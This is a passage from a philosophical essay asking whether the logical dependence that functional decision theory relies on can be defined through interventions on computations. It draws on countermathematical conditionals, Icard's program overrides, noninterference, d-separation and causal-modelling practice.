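Every equation in the table is true, and all three models give the correct products when nobody intervenes. They disagree only about the result of the intervention, which depends on how we chose to write the equations. If we write C = A + 7, we treat 7 × 14 as the result of adding 7 to 7 × 13, and if we write A = C − 7, we treat 7 × 13 as the result of subtracting 7 from 7 × 14. With physical variables, we can choose between models that have the same solutions by intervening and seeing what happens, but we can't do that with 7 × 13.

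The graphs that decision theorists use have the same feature. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already written down which city he will visit, based on a perfect prediction of where the traveller will be. Staying in Damascus is free, while fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Soares and Levinstein draw one arrow from the traveller's decision function to his act and another from the function to Death's location. On this graph, the traveller dies wherever he goes, so he may as well stay and save the dollar. If we delete the arrow to Death's location and calculate in the same way, a traveller who is sure that Death will be in Damascus has an excellent reason to flee.

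Soares and Levinstein do give a reason for the arrow. They hold that, whatever the right theory of logical suppositions turns out to be, copies of the same function move in "subjunctive lock-step", so that if one copy gave a different output on some input, the others would too. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what depends on what, and they adopt it before making any intervention.

Setting interventions can also imply too much dependence in physics. Einstein's field equations relate the matter and energy in a region to the geometry of spacetime there. We can set the matter and energy to a new value and calculate the geometry, which suggests causation. Woodward doubts that it is causation, because we cannot specify the matter and energy without referring to the geometry, so no intervention on one with respect to the other could meet M1 to M4. He concludes that the two may be related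 by law without either causing the other. Someone could likewise say that the products 7 × 13 and 7 × 14 are related but neither depends on the other. This position is consistent, but it would leave functional decision theory without the directed relation it needs.

### Why the circle seems fatal

These difficulties suggest an argument against any definition of logical dependence by logical interventions:

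1. The output of a fixed computation has only one possible value, so nobody can carry out a logical intervention on it and observe the result.
2. Claims about what would follow from the intervention must therefore rest on assumptions about which other facts would change and which would stay the same.
3. The truths of arithmetic do not settle these assumptions, since they are compatible with all three models in the table and with many more.
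4. To say which other facts would change is to say what depends logically on the output.

It follows that the definition gives each person back the relation that he or she put in.

If this is right, the definition does worse than Woodward's on three of the four tests for vicious circularity. Both fail the fourth, reduction, because each uses the kind of notion it defines. The definition fails the same-relation test because two people who disagree about whether 13 × 7 depends on 7 × 13 cannot agree about whether a change to 7 × 13 has left unchanged what an intervention must not change. Under Woodward's definition, the sailor and the meteorologist could agree that they were intervening on the needle even if they disagreed about whether needles cause storms.

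It also gives a beginner no way to start. The man who wondered whether his kicks brought down apples could kick trees at random times, but a child learning her tables cannot try out other values of 7 × 13, because writing 93 on the blackboard changes only the blackboard.

The failure of uniqueness seems to me the most damaging of these, at least for anyone who hoped to use the definition to settle a dispute. The sailor could keep his theory of barometers only by supposing that hands, magnets and draughts each interfere with the weather in a different way. Someone who prefers the second model in the table to the first needs no such assumptions, because no possible result counts against either model.

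The third premise is the most open to challenge, because even if arithmetic doesn't determine what would change along with 7 × 13, something else might.

### Intervening on the machine instead

Hardware is an obvious candidate for the intervention. An engineer can alter the multiplication circuit in the Paris calculator so that it gives 93 for 7 × 13. This change can meet all of Woodward's conditions, and anyone can check that the Tokyo calculator still shows 91. The intervention is well defined, but it reveals only ordinary causation inside one machine.

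If both calculators came from the same factory, the engineer could have altered the design before the factory built either of them. Both would then show 93. But 7 × 13 would still be 91, so the calculators would share a fault and neither would be computing that product any more. Altering the design also wouldn't affect a calculator that aliens had built independently, although it too agrees with the one in Paris.

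MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the same ambiguity for agents. Their graphs have one variable for an agent's decision and another for her policy, the rule that produces the decision. In their example, you play a prisoner's dilemma and can see that your opponent has the same source code as you. You know that a compiler will turn this code into the same policy for both of you, but you can find out what the policy does only by deciding. It is unclear what it would mean to intervene on your policy in this case.

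On one reading, the intervention changes the physical result of compiling your copy of the code. This may change your decision but not your twin's, because the graph has arrows from the shared source code to both policies, and changing your policy does not change the source code. An agent who reasons this way defects, even if she chooses a whole policy rather than a single act.

On the other reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles in all cases. Your twin's policy then changes with yours, the graph has an arrow from your policy to your twin's, and you cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call this an intervention on an abstract "logical" variable. They say we could instead draw arrows in both directions between the two policies, but they draw only one because they model the world from a particular agent's point of view. Presumably the twin would draw it the other way round.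 The direction of the arrow therefore depends on whose decision we are modelling, not on the code.

The two readings also differ in what evidence could support them. A causal decision theorist can, at least in principle, run a randomised trial. She finds enough similar agents in the same situation, assigns them acts at random in a way that no predictor could have foreseen, and records how well they do. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe, even in principle, how a functional decision theorist could find out the results of logical interventions. They think she would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. So their second reading gives no way to discover the relation it describes, though that relation is the right one, unlike the well-defined relation we get by intervening on the machine.

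### Whether arithmetic can do for 7 × 13 what Newton did for the moon

The objector may be asking for too much. Woodward accepts the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the moon's pull were different, even if no experiment could show it. Perhaps arithmetic, which is at least as well established as Newtonian mechanics, can replace an experiment on 7 × 13 in the same way.

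But Newton's theory allows the moon to have other masses. The force that raises the tides is proportional to the moon's mass, so if the moon had half its mass and everything else were the same, the force would be half as great. We can also test the theory on other bodies with other masses. Arithmetic has general laws too, and they cover other products such as 7 × 14 and 8 × 13, but they don't allow for a case in which 7 × 13 is 93.

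If we add that case to ordinary arithmetic anyway, we get a contradiction. Suppose 7 × 13 = 93. It also equals 91, so 93 = 91. Subtracting 91 from both sides gives 2 = 0, and halving gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by any number n then gives n = 0, so all numbers are equal, and if the Tokyo calculator shows 93, it also shows 5. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that Tokyo is in France. Woodward requires a determinate answer to what would follow from an intervention, and there is none if every statement follows. He also explicitly distinguishes physically impossible interventions, like the one on the moon, from logically or mathematically incoherent ones.

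Even without the contradiction, it is doubtful that arithmetic contains the right kind of information. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) notes that mathematical facts do not seem to capture dependence relations between numbers like those between causes and effects. The equations of Newton's theory can be read in either direction, as the example of the tides showed, but we can work out which direction is right from the pushes and pulls on real bodies. Arithmetic gives us the equation C = A + 7, but nothing like a push or pull to show whether C depends on A or A depends on C.

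### Supposing that 13 is not prime

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) propose a method for working out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, provided we are careful about what else we assume. They want to account for cases in which a mathematical fact helps to explain a physical one. Their main example is North American cicadas, which have life cycles of 13 or 17 years. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide regularly with predators that have cycles of 2 or 7 years. A 13-year cicada avoids this because 13 is prime. So it seems that if 13 had had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles.

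Baron and colleagues say that evaluating any such conditional means choosing what to hold fixed, changing something else, and following the consequences. Suppose John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot, and we ask what would have happened if he had worn a blue one. It would be silly to answer that his green jacket would have been blue, so green would have been blue, because that holds fixed the fact we meant to change, that he wore the green jacket. They think people who derive 0 = 1 from the supposition that 5 + 7 is 13 make the same mistake.

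Their remedy is to start with the change and hold some of number theory fixed. If a contradiction results, we hold less fixed, until we are keeping as much as we can without a contradiction. If there are several ways to do this, we pick the one that interests us in the context. For the cicadas, they replace multiplication with multiplication*, which gives the same results except that 2 and 6 give 13 rather than 12.

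To connect the change in arithmetic to the cicadas, they also hold fixed a correspondence between numbers and lengths of time in years. An interval of 13 years would then divide exactly into six two-year periods. A cicada with a 13-year cycle would coincide with two-year predators, so it would not have evolved. They do not hold fixed every correspondence between numbers and the world. If they did, a change in arithmetic might turn the inverse-square law of gravity into an inverse-cube law, and there would be no galaxies or cicadas.

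The method also gives the intended answers in other cases. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse, and the 13-year cicadas would be unaffected. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, nothing would change for the cicadas, because ecological conditions rule out predators with such long cycles.

We can treat the calculators in the same way. Let 7 ×* 13 be 93 and leave every other product unchanged. If we hold fixed that both calculators show the product, both show 93. This leads to no apparent contradiction, and it is the conclusion the functional decision theorist hoped for.

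### Objections to the method

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that contradictions return almost at once. Multiplication* still gives 2 ×* 3 = 6, so 2 ×* 6 = 13 implies 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 13. But it also gives 2 ×* 2 = 4 and 4 ×* 3 = 12, so 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 12, and therefore 12 = 13.

This derivation assumes that the grouping of the three numbers makes no difference. Baron and colleagues could give up that law for multiplication*, since a table of products with one altered entry is consistent as a table. But they also say that multiplication* keeps the theorems of multiplication, apart from the disruption involved in changing the factors of 13, and Kasirzadeh is right that the disruption spreads. For instance, it is no longer true that every number greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. Baron and colleagues anticipate that further contradictions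 may turn up, and propose to deal only with those that matter to their question. Kasirzadeh replies that classical logic does not distinguish harmless contradictions from harmful ones.

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Baron and colleagues think they can usually manage without such a logic. Kasirzadeh doubts that it would help, since we would still need a principled way to tell which contradictions are acceptable. Blocking the inference that Tokyo is in France would also not be enough to determine what the Tokyo calculator shows.

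Another objection, from Tump's *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* (2021), is that the method changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues had considered a similar worry, that when we suppose 17 is not prime, we are only imagining a different use of the word "17". They reply that 17 would still come between 16 and 18, or that we can stipulate that we are talking about 17, just as we can stipulate that we are talking about Nixon when we imagine him losing an election. They add that we can suppose that the Riemann hypothesis, a statement in number theory, is true or that it is false. One of these is impossible, but neither supposition is about words.

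These replies may be enough for 17, which has plenty of other properties that identify it, but they are less convincing for a product. If 7 ×* 13 is not what we get by adding thirteen sevens, we have no reason to expect a properly working calculator to show it.

Kasirzadeh's most relevant objection concerns the choice between impossible situations. Suppose that 13 stopped being prime in another way, by having 1 as its only factor. Then a 13-year cycle would coincide with even fewer predators, and the cicadas would keep it, which reverses the verdict. This change also seems smaller, since 13 loses one factor instead of gaining two. She suspects that Baron and colleagues choose the situation with multiplication* because it gives the answer they already expect. They come close to agreeing. They say they are assuming that the conditionals about cicadas are true and working out what we must hold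 fixed to get that result, and they write "And so we pass the buck" when they ask what justifies holding it fixed.

### Does choosing what to hold fixed restore the circle?

The choice is fairly harmless for Baron and colleagues' purposes. They start from an explanation that they take to be correct and show how to represent it, so they are entitled to use what they know about it. But someone who wants to define logical dependence doesn't have a list of correct answers to start from.

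The earlier program prints the difference between 7 × 13 and 13 × 7. If 7 × 13 were 93, we could keep the fact that 13 × 7 is 91, so that the program prints 2, or keep the law that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so that it prints 0. The advice to pick the one that interests us does not determine whether the two products depend on each other.

The same thing happens with the link between the product and the display. The Tokyo calculator shows the product of 7 and 13, and it also shows the sum of 56, 28 and 7, because that is how it multiplies. If we change the product to 93 and hold the first description fixed, the calculator shows 93. If we instead hold the second fixed and leave addition alone, it still shows 91. To choose between them, we have to decide whether the display depends on the product or only on the additions, which is what we wanted to learn from the intervention.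 Baron and colleagues note in a footnote that one could take the link between mathematics and the world to be a relation of counterfactual dependence, but that in their context this threatens to be circular.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, extend the method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. As Kasirzadeh reports it, their rule is to hold fixed as much as possible "upstream" of the changed fact and let what is "downstream" vary. The upstream facts are those the changed fact depends on, and the downstream facts are those that depend on it. The rule is sensible if we already know which facts are upstream and which are downstream, but it is openly circular as part of a definition of dependence.

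A similar rule for physical events does not have this problem. If we ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock at a bottle, we can hold fixed everything up to the moment of the throw and let the rest vary. We can use a clock to determine what came before the throw without knowing whether the rock broke the bottle. Numerical order can't play the same role for computations, because we can get 7 × 13 = 91 from 7 × 14 = 98 as easily as the other way round. To avoid the circularity, we would need another way to order computations that doesn't require already knowing which depend on which. The text of a computer program is a natural place to look, because it specifies what to compute from what.

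## Letting the program's text say what an intervention does

Arithmetic doesn't determine whether 7 × 14 comes from 7 × 13 or the other way round. But a program that computes both numbers has to get each from something, and we can read in its text how it does so. If one of its lines is y = x + 7, that line sets y to the current value of x plus 7. So we can put a different number in x, run the rest of the program, and see what happens to y.

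### Overriding a variable

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* turns this idea into a definition. An intervention specifies values for some of a program's variables and converts the program into a new one. The new program first stores those values. It then follows the old instructions in the same order, but ignores any instruction to change one of those variables. We can call this overriding a variable. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) uses the same definition.

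Overriding resembles a setting intervention, but afterwards we carry out the program's instructions one at a time, and their order can matter. With equations, we instead look for values that satisfy all of them at once.

Icard's example is about Alf and his neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each neighbour would help Alf if he were in trouble, but not if the other were already on the way. Each looks once to see whether the other is going. If not, he or she gets ready and goes, without looking again. As a program:

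1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't going, Bea decides to go.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't going, Cam decides to go.
3. Bea goes if she has decided to.
4. Cam goes if he has decided to.

At the start, Alf is fine and nobody is going anywhere. If we override Alf's situation so that he is in trouble, both neighbours decide to go and then do so. If we also override Bea so that she is going from the start, Cam sees her at step 2 and stays at home.

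Solving equations can't give this pair of results. Suppose some equations have a solution in which Alf is in trouble and both neighbours go. If we replace Bea's equation with "Bea is going", the same values still satisfy every equation, so Cam still goes. Equations could give the right answers if Bea had a separate variable for each moment, but Ibeling and Icard think requiring every model to include times is too strict. The two methods agree on simple programs that assign each variable once and use only variables that already have a value.

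Icard then defines dependence. X is a direct cause of Y in a program if Y takes different values under two interventions that override every variable except Y and differ only in the value they give X.

### Two programs for 91 and 98

Here are two programs that store the same numbers, with the results of overriding each variable:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First line | x = 7 × 13 | y = 7 × 14 |
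| Second line | y = x + 7 | x = y − 7 |
| Result when nobody intervenes | x = 91, y = 98 | x = 91, y = 98 |
| Result of overriding x with 93 | x = 93, y = 100 | x = 93, y = 98 |
| Result of overriding y with 100 | x = 91, y = 100 | x = 93, y = 100 |

In Program 1, y depends on x, and in Program 2, x depends on y. These answers don't conflict, because they are about different programs. By contrast, when we tried to model the products themselves, several sets of true equations gave different answers about what would change along with 7 × 13, and we had no way to choose between them.

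This definition does better than Woodward's on the tests for vicious circularity. It passes even the reduction test, since we can state the rules of a programming language as a table of which symbol to write next, without using the word "cause". Two people who disagree about whether y depends on x can still override x in the same way, because the instructions for doing so don't mention y. A beginner can work through the altered program with pencil and paper. Once we have chosen the variables, a deterministic program that halts has only one result for each override, so there are no rival answers to rule out.

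A practical limit is that no general method can always determine whether one variable is a direct cause of another, as Icard proves. If the variable is a direct cause, we will eventually find out by trying one pair of overrides after another, but if it isn't, the search may never end.

The definition also avoids the contradictions that follow from supposing that 7 × 13 is 93. When we override x, we get another program, in which x is 93 and the result of the multiplication goes unused. That program runs without contradiction because 7 × 13 is still 91. For the same reason, though, we can't learn from its result what would follow if the product were different.

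So the dependence we have defined belongs to a program's text, not the numbers it computes. Changing the text can remove the dependence without changing the results. For example, compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often work out constants in advance. A compiler might turn Program 1 into "x = 91, y = 98". The new version stores the same numbers, but overriding x no longer changes y.

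A program's text can be written to produce almost any pattern of dependence. Ibeling and Icard prove that any finite list of claims about what would happen under various overrides is true of some program, provided the list is consistent in a rather weak logic. Their proof uses a program that can detect overrides. It tries to flip a variable between 0 and 1, checks whether the value changed, and then restores it. If the value didn't change, the variable is being overridden, and the program can then produce whatever result the list requires. We could similarly write a program that stores 91 in x and 98 in y when left alone, but puts 5 in y whenever anyone overrides x, even with 91. The numbers 91 and 98 are therefore no evidence of whether either depends on the other.

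The definition also doesn't separate logical dependence from causal dependence. As Icard notes, a program can represent both "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken" and "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue", and we evaluate both by overriding a variable. He considers this an advantage, because many ordinary conditionals mix the two kinds of dependence. But we have to know what the variables stand for to tell which dependences are logical.

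### Noninterference

Security researchers define dependence using only a program's inputs and outputs. They want to know whether a secret, such as a password, can affect what an attacker sees. A program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that differ only in their secret inputs give the same public outputs. More generally, we can say, without using causal terms, that an output depends on an input if two runs that differ only in that input give different outputs.

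*Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates noninterference with very short programs. Each has a secret number h and computes a public output, the remainder when h + v is divided by 2. In one program, v is a copy of h, so the sum is always even. The output is therefore always 0, and the program satisfies noninterference. In another, v is 0, so the output reveals whether h is odd.

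In the first of these programs, h is still a direct cause of the output on Icard's definition. If we hold v at 0 and change h from 2 to 3, the output changes from 0 to 1. The two definitions disagree because h affects the output by two routes, which cancel. Woodward distinguishes direct from total causes for the same reason. Noninterference doesn't depend on the routes, so if two programs compute the same function, either both satisfy it or neither does, even if their text differs.

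Noninterference seems to avoid depending on the text, as we wanted, but it needs an input that can vary. We could give Program 1 an input n and let x be 7n, with y = x + 7 as before. Changing n changes both x and y, so both depend on n, but this leaves open whether y depends on x. We could instead treat the second line as a separate program with x as its input, and then y does depend on x. But the second line of Program 2 computes x from y, so the text again determines the direction of dependence.

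In *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, Miao (2023) defines causation as a function from causes to effects, without mentioning interventions. He attributes its asymmetry to the fact that some functions have no inverse. For example, 3 and −3 both have the square 9, so we can't recover the original number from its square. But this doesn't give a direction between x and y, because subtracting 7 undoes adding 7.

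For 7 × 13 itself, the trouble is that nothing varies. Ascari and colleagues use an equivalent form of noninterference for deterministic programs, which is that every possible value of the secret can occur together with every possible value of the output. They call the two independent in that case, and they note that anything with only one possible value is trivially independent of everything else. The product 7 × 13 can only be 91. It is therefore independent of 13 × 7, of the Tokyo display, and even of itself. (*Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for programs that use randomness, where independence is a matter of probabilities. A quantity that is certain to be 91 is independent of everything in that sense too.)

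Another program in *Violet* shows that when a program makes arbitrary choices, its output can depend on h without revealing anything about h. Here v is 0 or 1, chosen without regard to h. The output can be 0 or 1 whatever h is, so an attacker who sees it learns nothing about h, and the program counts as secure. But if h had been greater by 1 in a particular run, and v had been the same, the output would have been different. To find out what depends on h, rather than what reveals it, we have to compare runs in which the arbitrary choices are the same.

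### A theorem about d-separation

Causal modellers use a test called d-separation to read off from a graph which variables are unconnected once we hold certain others fixed. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation uses the first. A path between two variables can follow the arrows or go against them, and a variable M on the path can block it in either of two ways:

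- If M passes influence along a chain (X → M → Y) or is a common cause (X ← M → Y), it blocks the path when we hold M fixed.
- If M is a common effect (X → M ← Y), it blocks the path unless we hold fixed either M or something further along the arrows from M.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked in at least one place. Air pressure is a common cause of the barometer needle's position and of storms. The needle and the storms are therefore d-separated if we hold the pressure fixed, but not otherwise.

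The rule for common effects is less obvious. Suppose a staircase light has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and is on when exactly one of them is up. The switches' positions are independent, but if we know that the light is on, we can infer one from the other.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, show that d-separation is equivalent to a condition inspired by noninterference. They give every variable an adjustable term of its own, which stands for influences that the graph leaves out. To test whether X and Y are separated while some other variables stay fixed, we proceed as follows:

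1. Start with any situation in which the fixed variables have their required values.
2. Change X by adjusting its own term or those of variables upstream of it, without going through a fixed variable.
3. If this disturbs a fixed variable, restore it by adjusting its own term or those upstream of it, again without going through another fixed variable. If the repair disturbs other fixed variables, repair those in the same way.
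4. Once all the fixed variables have their required values again and X still has its new value, check whether Y has changed.

X and Y are "semantically separated" if changing X never leads to a change in Y, whatever functions the arrows stand for and whichever repairs we choose. On the staircase, flipping the downstairs switch turns the light off, and we might flip the upstairs switch to turn it back on. This repair changes the upstairs switch, so the two switches are not separated when the light has to be on.

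Zhang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that two variables are semantically separated exactly when they are d-separated. If we hold nothing fixed, X and Y are semantically separated when changing X and the variables upstream of it never changes Y. This is very close to noninterference, with X and the variables upstream of it as the secret inputs. But it doesn't define causation, because the needle and the storms fail the condition even though neither causes the other. They fail it because the air pressure is upstream of the needle and also affects the storms.

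The theorem assumes that the graph has no cycles, that variables have at least two possible values, and that each variable depends only on its own adjustable term and the variables with arrows into it. It therefore uses only functions and their values to explain what the arrows imply, but it takes the arrows as given. This is reasonable in science because experiments can show that a graph is wrong. Suppose a graph has no path between caffeine and exam results. If a researcher changes students' caffeine intake, adjusting nothing else except what is upstream of it, and their results change, the graph is wrong.

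A fixed computation does not satisfy these assumptions, since it has one possible value and nothing to adjust. If we add an imaginary term e and say that 7 × 13 is 91 + e, we also need to know whether 7 × 14 is 98 + e or still 98. The answer depends on whether the graph has an arrow from 7 × 13 to 7 × 14, and no experiment could show that we had drawn the graph wrongly.

### Why programmers disagree about dependence

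Programmers often disagree about dependence, which they would rarely do if a program's text determined everything about it. *How an Ancient Philosophy Problem Explains Software Dependence* (2022), a blog post for programmers, begins by asking whether readers have ever tried to remove a dependency from a project and been unsure whether they had succeeded. The paper behind it, *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020), argues that the question "Does A depend on B?" is usually incomplete until we specify which property of A we care about, which kind of behaviour we are considering, and which changes to B we allow.

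The property matters in their story of a company that wants to track how people use its app. The company buys an analytics library but keeps it behind a layer of its own code, so that the app won't depend on the library. Later it switches to another library to save bandwidth. The app's features did not depend on the first library, but its bandwidth use did, which explains how replacing something the app supposedly didn't depend on could still affect the app.

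Whether one program depends on another can vary with the kind of behaviour in question. Suppose an app stores its data in PostgreSQL, a database system, but uses only commands that would work equally well in other database systems. When the app runs, its results come from PostgreSQL's code, so in that sense it depends on PostgreSQL, but its correctness doesn't depend on any feature that only PostgreSQL has.

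A more serious difficulty is deciding which changes to permit. Changing almost any part of a program could crash it, so if we allow every change, everything depends on everything else. Some overrides are also misleading. Suppose a program stores text together with its length. If we override the length with 1,000 and leave a five-letter word in place, the program may crash, but this doesn't show that long texts cause the bug we were looking for. Koppel and Jackson conclude that a program's text does not generally contain enough information to determine what depends on what, because the answer also depends on which changes its programmers consider reasonable.

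They also think that Icard's interventions are too limited. Holding a variable fixed throughout a run gives us no way to change it only on the fifth pass through a loop, for example. Their own interventions can alter single steps, and they allow further changes to be made at the same time. This creates new disagreements, as in one of their examples:

a = 1

b = 1

if a = 1 then x = a, otherwise x = b

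The program ends with x = 1. If we change a to 2, the last line uses b instead, and x is still 1. But if we also force the program to take the first branch, x becomes 2, so Koppel and Jackson's definition counts the first line as a cause of x being 1. The second line also counts as a cause, even though the original run never used b, because x becomes 2 if we change b to 2 and force the other branch. Koppel and Jackson report that they disagree about whether this is reasonable.

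These choices don't make the definition circular, as long as we can make them without knowing what depends on what. In Program 1, for example, y being over 50 depends on x if we may override x with 40, but not if x has to be at least 70. Either way, we can specify the range for x before we know anything about y. A rule against changes that create new dependences would be circular, because we would have to know what depends on what to apply it. Once we have chosen the property, the definition and the permitted changes, the program's text determines whether the dependence holds.

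### Two programs that share no text

The method is less useful for the case functional decision theorists care about. Suppose the Paris calculator runs "p = 7 × 13" and the Tokyo calculator runs "t = 56 + 28 + 7". Overriding p with 93 leaves t at 91, just as rewiring the Paris display did. Likewise, if different people wrote the programs of an agent and her predictor, overriding the agent's output doesn't change the prediction, and an agent who reasons this way defects against her twin.

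Koppel and Jackson describe a robot that has the same feature. Five controllers vote on whether it should turn left or right. They use different algorithms but always agree, so changing any one of them never changes what the robot does, and we would have to change three. A functional decision theorist may want to say that if the correct answer had been "right" instead of "left", all five would have voted differently. But none of the controllers has a variable for the correct answer, so we can't override it.

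In online discussions of functional decision theory, critics have used this contrast to argue that computational causality is easy to define and logical causality is not. We find the values of a program's variables by running it, but there is no comparable procedure for getting the truth values of mathematical statements from a graph of which ones depend on which. Pearl uses a causal model to work out what would have happened, whereas supporters of logical causality often hope to derive the dependence from claims about what would have happened.

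The critics add that functions rarely play any part in a system's history. If someone asks a programmer for code that squares numbers, it is fairly natural to say that the squaring function influenced what the code does. But humans evolved, and nobody implemented a function in them. Supporters of logical causality also want it to cover more than copies of a program. For example, they want it to connect a computation with a search for proofs about that computation, though the two may share hardly any steps.

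One reply is that we can write a larger program that contains both the agent and the predictor. The obvious candidate is a simulation of all the particles in both places. But overriding the particles in the agent's hand as she presses a button wouldn't affect her twin in another room, so this program supports the causal decision theorist. To get the other answer, the larger program has to represent the decision procedure itself. It could do so like this:

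d = procedure(situation)

agent = d

twin = d

Overriding d changes both moves. But here is another program with the same results:

agent = procedure(situation)

twin = procedure(situation)

Now overriding either move doesn't change the other. Rewriting the definition of "procedure" instead would change both moves, and Koppel and Jackson's approach allows such changes. But if the twin's programmer wrote her own version, the program would contain two definitions, and rewriting one wouldn't affect the other.

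Koppel and Jackson discuss two programs, one that writes a file and another that reads it. If someone changes either program alone, the second can no longer parse the file, yet they hold that neither program depends on the other. Both may depend on a shared description of the file format. Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs have the same shape, with the agent's decision function in place of the file format. But engineers can revise a file format and update both programs to match, whereas nobody can change what a given function returns on a given input.

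The larger program therefore contains a link only if its author puts one there. Programmers often replace the version that runs the procedure twice with the version that runs it once to save time. It would be odd if this made it rational to cooperate with a twin. The replacement is safe because the two calls are sure to return the same move, so one variable can stand for both. But 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 are also sure to give the same result, and we still don't know whether a logical intervention could change one without the other. We can't use the larger program to settle that question until we decide whether it should have one variable or two.

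## Choosing which program variables can be set separately

Causal modellers have a rule that seems to settle whether 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 should have one variable or two. Variables belong in the same model only if they are independently settable, meaning that every combination of their individually possible values is jointly possible. A barometer needle and the weather satisfy this rule, because the needle can point to "fair" in a storm.

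### Why modellers avoid logically related variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If she hadn't said hello, she couldn't have said it loudly, but her saying hello didn't cause her to say it loudly. Lewis excluded such cases from his theory of causation by requiring that a cause and its effect not be logically related. Halpern and Hitchcock think causal models supply a reason for this restriction. If a model had one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says hello loudly, someone could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which is meaningless.

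Using one variable where there should be two is also a mistake. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A modeller might use a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. That variable describes what happened, but it can't represent the possibility that both rocks hit or that neither does. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that in this model the breaking of the bottle never depends on Suzy's throw. Similarly, a model with one variable for both calculators' displays would be right about every multiplication, but it couldn't represent an engineer rewiring only the Paris calculator.

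When variables break the rule, the modeller can often replace them. A train can't be on the left and right tracks at once, so Halpern and Hitchcock suggest using variables for whether each track is blocked, since both tracks can be blocked at once. The modeller can also drop a variable. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, considers a car's speed, the distance it travels and the time it takes, any two of which determine the third. Schenone argues that distance and time define speed rather than cause it, so the model should contain only distance and time.

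Dropping a variable doesn't always help. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe someone who divides each day between work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The hours must add up to 24, so the four amounts can't all be set separately. If this person exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether that is an intervention on exercise or on work, and nobody can separate the health effects of exercising more from those of working less. Leaving work out of the model would hide this problem without solving it.

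Another option is to keep the variables and forbid some interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use models that come with a list of allowed interventions. They give the example of a 100-by-100 grid of pixels, each black or white. One variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Each count can be anything from 0 to 5,000, but the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts never differ by more than 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000 therefore forces the left count to be at least 2,500. Because the counts constrain each other in this way, Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that set both together.

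### A second circle

In all these cases, the modeller uses logical knowledge to choose the variables or the interventions. We know from the meanings of the words that nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, and from the geometry of the grid that its upper and left halves overlap. This is harmless when the model is about physical causes, because the modeller assumes logical relations and investigates causal ones. We still need an experiment to find out whether a loud hello wakes the baby.

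In modelling logical dependence, the modeller seems to assume what the model was supposed to show. To decide whether 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 may have separate variables, we have to know how they are logically related, but we wanted to learn that by intervening on one and seeing what happens to the other. This is a second circularity, because even with a non-circular account of what it is for a logical intervention to act only "through" its target, we would need a list of variables before intervening on any of them.

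Schenone's theory contains a version of this circle. He describes one of his axioms as requiring variables to be logically independent, but the axiom actually states that in any group of variables, at least one has no cause within the group, so causes never form a loop. This is a condition on causes, so checking it requires knowing what causes what. It also doesn't seem to exclude Martha's two variables, because a single arrow from "says hello" to "says hello loudly" does not form a loop.

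Modellers can at least make their logical assumptions explicit. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds constraints to causal models. The equations still represent causes, while the constraints have no direction and limit which combinations of values are possible. For example, if we count only two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, their levels must add up to the total. An intervention that sets LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180 breaks this constraint, so the model has no solution. Any claim about what would follow then counts as true, because there is no solution in which it is false.

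Some sensible interventions also have no solution until we disconnect a variable from its equation. Suppose an equation sets the temperature to 35 degrees Celsius, and a constraint links the Celsius and Fahrenheit variables. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the equation still keeps the Celsius variable at 35, which breaks the constraint. If we also disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation, the constraint makes it 40.

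Sometimes we can choose which variable to disconnect. If we raise total cholesterol and disconnect LDL, LDL rises and HDL stays the same. If we disconnect HDL instead, HDL rises and LDL stays the same. The choice matters to the patient because LDL clogs the arteries and HDL helps to clear them.

We can try the same approach on the products. Let A be 7 × 13, with the equation A = 91, and let B be 13 × 7, with no equation. If we add the constraint that A = B, setting A to 93 makes B 93 too, as a functional decision theorist would hope. But arithmetic also tells us that A = 91, and we have as much reason to make this a constraint as A = B. If we add it, setting A to 93 has no solution, so it is true in the model both that B would be 93 and that B would still be 91. Lewis's account of impossible suppositions had the same result.

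To get a useful answer, we have to include one truth about the products as a constraint and leave out another, and we have no rule for choosing which to include. Beckers and colleagues did not design constraints for this purpose, but they say a more systematic understanding of which interventions are meaningful would be useful.

### One circuit with two sets of variables

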